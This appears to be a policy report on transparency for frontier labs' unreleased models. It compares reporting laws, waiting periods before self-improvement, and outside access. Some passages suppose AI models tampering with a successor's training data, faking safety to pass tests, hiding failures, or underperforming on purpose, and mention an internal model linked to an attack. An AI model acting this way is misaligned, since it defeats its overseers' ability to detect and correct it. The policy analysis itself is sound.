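Sixteen companies promised in the Seoul commitments of 2024 to assess their models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training" (quoted in Delaney et al.). The companies' own policies also cover internal use. Google DeepMind's policy describes safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. A company could keep all of these promises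 without publishing a score.

Anthropic comes closest to regular public reporting. In its scaling policy, it commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with redactions where necessary, and the reports can cover unreleased models. The public learned about Model 2 because this schedule does not depend on product launches.

However, the reports are an inadequate source of top internal scores. The February 2026 report left out Mythos Preview. The August report described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" and gave a company-wide estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but neither is a benchmark result.

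The most informative public numbers on Anthropic's internal models are the index scores in METR's October assessment, but neither METR nor Anthropic has to update them on a fixed schedule. OpenAI also has no fixed schedule for publishing its figures on how often its agents complete research tasks. Because those figures are averages, they would not show the best result of its strongest model.

A company can normally break its own policy without legal consequences, but under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to comply with the safety framework it publishes under that law. Charnock and colleagues suggest including benchmark scores for internal models in the private reports that such laws require. A company could go further and promise quarterly public scores in its framework, which would make the promise enforceable. The promise would have to be in that framework rather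 than in another company policy. Anthropic, for example, keeps its scaling policy separate from the framework it publishes for California. The company could later withdraw the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

### What is missing from a duty of regular public scores

| Rule or promise | Reaches internal models | Timing | Scores required | Who sees the information | What is missing |
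|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, release report | No | At deployment | No; summaries of results | The public | Internal models, fixed dates, named benchmarks |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Yes | Every three months, or a schedule the company sets | No | A few state officials | Named benchmarks, publication |
| RAISE, from 2027 | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts | No, unless the state adds a rule | State officials | Named benchmarks, publication |
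| SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yes | Summaries every three months; audits yearly | No | Officials see the summaries; the public sees redacted audits | Named benchmarks, a duty to audit scores |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | At market release; updates generally every six months | Evaluation results, but not top internal scores | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Clear coverage of internal models, publication of scores |
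| Executive order of June 2026 | Only if the company asks or offers access | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Classified tests | The government and those it chooses | A duty to take part, fixed dates, publication |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | None announced | Not settled | Legal force, named benchmarks, publication |
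| Securities law | Only where the facts are material | Registration statements and regular filings | No | Investors and the public | A duty to report scores that are not material |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Yes, but not always the newest | Every three to six months | No | The public, with redactions | Legal force, named benchmarks, the best model on a set date |

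## Giving outsiders the models instead of the scores

A score shows how a model did on tasks that someone chose in advance. People who can use the model can also try it on their own work, look for ways around its safeguards, and come across abilities that no benchmark measures. Several proposals would therefore give outsiders the models themselves, and one would open up nearly all the research behind them.

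### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

Patel's proposal, the most widely discussed of these, amends an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes a pause in AI development but proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version and that Amodei says the delay could grow.

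Forecasts suggest the wait would slow progress by months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

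The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose AI makes research speed up by a small fraction g each day. Using a model that is w days behind then costs about g × w of each day's progress. Adding up the lost time gives:

total delay ≈ w × ln(final research speed / starting research speed)

If AI eventually makes research ten times faster, the natural logarithm is 2.3, so the loss is about 138 days for a 60-day wait and about 32 days for a 14-day wait. The formula is rough for long waits, but these results are close to Gould and Bostock's 126 and 37 days.

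In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and assumes that only six more generations of Claude may be left once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

The waiting period alone tells outsiders nothing. A company could keep a model secret throughout the wait and go on doing so afterwards.

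### Ninety days in public

Patel proposes that no company could use a model to build its successor until customers had been using it for at least 90 days. The company could take the time it needed to build safeguards before release, and the 90 days would start only at release. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that while American companies waited. Anthropic, for example, could use Mythos for its own research only if Fable was also on sale.

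The table applies the different rules to Mythos Preview. It assumes that Anthropic finished training the early version on 24 February 2026, when staff first used it, and that Fable 5 counts as its public version. It also ignores the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable.

| Rule | Earliest use in AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
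| Brinton's rule (release first, with no further wait) | 9 June |
| Patel's 90 days after release | 7 September |

Anthropic would probably have released a public version sooner under either of the last two rules, because every day of delay would have held up its research. That pressure to release is the rules' main attraction for anyone who wants a smaller capability gap, but it could also lead a company to release a model with weak safeguards.

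Outsiders would learn how the model behaves with millions of users, some of them hostile. For example, the way around Fable 5's safeguards became known within three days of the launch, and a benchmark score would not have revealed it. But if the public version refused to do advanced AI research, customers could not measure the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement. They would learn more about that ability from the unrestricted model's score.

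Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their best models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that if a company can't trust a model with the public, it should trust it even less to build its successor. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping a customer make a bioweapon, they won't reliably catch it tampering with the next model's training data.

This reply is strong if the worry is that the model will act against its developer's wishes, but weaker if the worry is misuse. A perfectly obedient model may be safe with vetted researchers but dangerous with a terrorist who has bypassed its filters, so a company could reasonably use it internally and still refuse to sell it.

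AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds most of Patel's case convincing but doubts that three months without a serious failure would show that a model is safe for recursive self-improvement. If a model completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so a million trouble-free tasks would be compatible with 30 failures in the next ten million. The rate could also be higher inside the company, where the model has opportunities that customers never give it. Customers may also not notice a failure that the model hides.

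The rule would also place a heavy burden on companies. In a passage that AdamYedidia quotes, Patel cites an estimate, from a leaked investor letter, that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. Much of that use is presumably work the rule would restrict.

### Release first, with no further wait

Brinton would let companies use a model for internal research only from the day it is publicly released. Brinton concedes that this would not slow AI down enough on its own. The proposal's advantages are that it is clear, wouldn't badly hurt the companies' revenue, and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

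*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, also favors public release before internal use, at least for models nearly able to automate AI research. A model that does this research can shape its successor's goals. If it passes on bad goals, checking the successor just before release may be too late, because a sufficiently capable successor could pass the tests by pretending to be safe.

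According to the essay, the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly that it helps rivals with their research. The essay's guess is that the benefits are larger, and it suggests blocking advanced AI research in the public version. It predicts that delay would reduce misuse in the near term, with an unclear effect over the following few years. In the long run, delay would probably do harm, because society learns to defend itself by dealing with a series of small improvements.

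The rule would be harder to enforce than its simple wording suggests. Anyone can see when a model goes on sale, but only the company's records show whether engineers used an unreleased one. Lawmakers would also have to decide where one model ends and its successor begins. During training, engineers often use a model's own answers to improve it, and a literal reading of the rule might forbid that.

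### Access for rivals

A proposal called internal model transparency would require a company that starts using a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies. Its main purpose is to change companies' incentives. Suppose Google DeepMind has the best model for science and Anthropic the best for coding. Without the requirement, Anthropic could use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake DeepMind. If DeepMind could also use the coding model, along with its own scientific data, it would stay ahead. A model that is good at AI research would no longer give its owner an advantage over rivals, so companies would invest less in building one.

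Whether companies would slow down depends on how much such a model earns from customers. Suppose a coding model costs $5 billion to build and brings in $3 billion from customers, plus $4 billion from getting ahead of rivals. The company would build it today, but not if sharing it meant losing the $4 billion. If customers would pay $6 billion, the company would build it under either rule. The proposal acknowledges this problem, and coding models do sell well. It also acknowledges that sharing would probably speed up AI at first by bringing weaker companies back into the race, but no single company could then easily pull far ahead.

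Rivals would learn much more from testing a model than from seeing its score. They have the expertise and the motive to expose a competitor's dangerous model, though they also have a motive to exaggerate the danger. An internal OpenAI research model was behind the attack on Hugging Face, and safety teams at other companies might have spotted the problem if they had been able to test the model. But the public would learn only what the rivals chose to publish.

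An inspector would mainly have to check that rivals can use every model that a company's own staff use widely. The inspector would also have to check that the company isn't evading the rule by serving rivals a weakened version or charging an absurd price.

### Access for ten thousand researchers

In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo asks companies to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model still in internal use. The researchers would look for dangerous behavior and study how to make the models safer. They would use the models through an API, so they could not copy the weights, and the company would monitor them heavily.

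Outsiders with access to a model could test it on new tasks, look for signs of deliberate underperformance, and check published scores. *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that giving access only to selected outsiders would lose most of the benefits of a full release, because far fewer people would see what the model can do. But that guess is about limited access in general, and ten thousand researchers free to publish could inform the public far better than a few dozen business partners.

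With a group this large, the company should expect some bad actors. If each researcher independently had a 0.1% chance of working for a hostile government or criminal group, the group would include about ten such people on average, and the chance of it including none would be less than 1 in 20,000. Safety would therefore depend more on the monitoring than on the vetting. Kokotajlo thinks the extra scrutiny is worth the risk.

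Computing would also cost money. In *AI*, a newsletter post about unreleased models, Parekh (2026) prices one 36-hour research run of 31 million tokens at about $1,250. Ten thousand researchers each doing one such run a week would use about $650 million of computing a year at list prices. The company's own costs would presumably be lower, and governments or charities could pay part of the bill.

### Opening the research itself

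In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI. Under its policy of "total research transparency", anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including code and experimental results, and could pay to run the same experiments. Model weights would stay secret even from the researchers, as would customer data and some training data.

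The plan would keep the weights inside the research data centers by limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. A thief who controlled that entire channel could still take out one terabyte of weights in about 12 days, so the plan also needs its other safeguard, a public copy of everything that leaves.

Algorithms are much harder to contain, because people can remember them. The plan gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three versions of the deal.

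| Version | What leaves the research data centers, apart from finished models | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, open to everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both governments, and researchers who come and go | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Nothing; researchers live on site and can't send information out | 14% |

On these guesses, full openness would leak only 20 percentage points more than filtered reports, because even then researchers would leave with many of the ideas in their heads. Preventing most of the leakage would require confining the researchers, which few of them would accept. Even full openness would leak less than 100%, partly because some progress comes from large datasets that would stay inside. A fourth option, banning large-scale AI research, would leave no new algorithms to leak.

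The plan favors total transparency on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects that use leaked algorithms, and that companies would race less if they couldn't keep a new algorithm to themselves. One drawback is that companies might avoid studying their models' misbehavior because they could no longer hide embarrassing results, just as a duty to publish scores could discourage testing.

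On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains what openness would have added to METR's risk report. METR had to show the companies how each question related to the risk of AI acting against human wishes. It could ask whether a model reasons in a form people can't read (all four companies said theirs did not), but it couldn't make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". That left little chance of discovering a danger nobody had thought of, and a list of benchmark scores is just as unlikely to reveal one.

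Cotra also thinks rules would be easier to enforce if everyone could see whether companies were following them and researchers at rival companies could object to breaches of their spirit. But she calls total transparency "a very tall order", given what the companies and the United States would lose, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

### Comparison with regular scores

| Proposal | What outsiders learn | Misuse risk | Main cost | Enforcement |
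|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular scores | Ability on chosen tasks | Very low | Testing and review | Easy to see a missed deadline; hard to find a hidden result |
| Amodei's wait | Nothing by itself | None added | Slower research | Needs records of internal use |
| Brinton's rule | Behavior in ordinary use | High without good safeguards | Help for rivals | Release is visible; internal use is not |
| Patel's rule | The same, for 90 days before research use | High without good safeguards | Help for rivals and slower research | The same as for Brinton's rule |
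| Access for rivals | Detailed knowledge, but mostly for rivals | Moderate | Loss of competitive advantage | Needs checks for weakened versions and high prices |
| Access for ten thousand researchers | Independent tests of ability and safety | Moderate, with monitoring | Computing and supervision | Researchers can report missing access, but may not know of a hidden model |
| Total research transparency | Almost everything except the weights | Depends on what the research reveals | Trade secrets and much of the US lead | Needs an international deal; easier to check afterwards |

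Scores could make a waiting period more useful to outsiders. Lawmakers could require a company to publish its scores within the first 14 days of a 60-day wait, leaving outsiders at least 46 days to respond before the model began helping to build its successor. For Mythos Preview, those 46 days would have run from 10 March to 25 April. The scores could also help determine whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities", the condition that triggers Amodei's wait.

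Researchers with access could use a published score to check that they have the model the company tested. Suppose a company reports 62% on 200 hacking tasks, but researchers who run the same tasks under the same conditions get 45%. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The company may have given them a weaker version or overstated its own result, and an auditor could find out which.

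If a model is too easy to misuse to release publicly, a government could still let the company use it for internal research if the company publishes the model's scores and gives vetted researchers access. Those researchers could look for behavior that benchmarks miss, and the public would know roughly how capable the model was. This would be a compromise with Patel's rule, which would bar the company from using such a model to build its successor.
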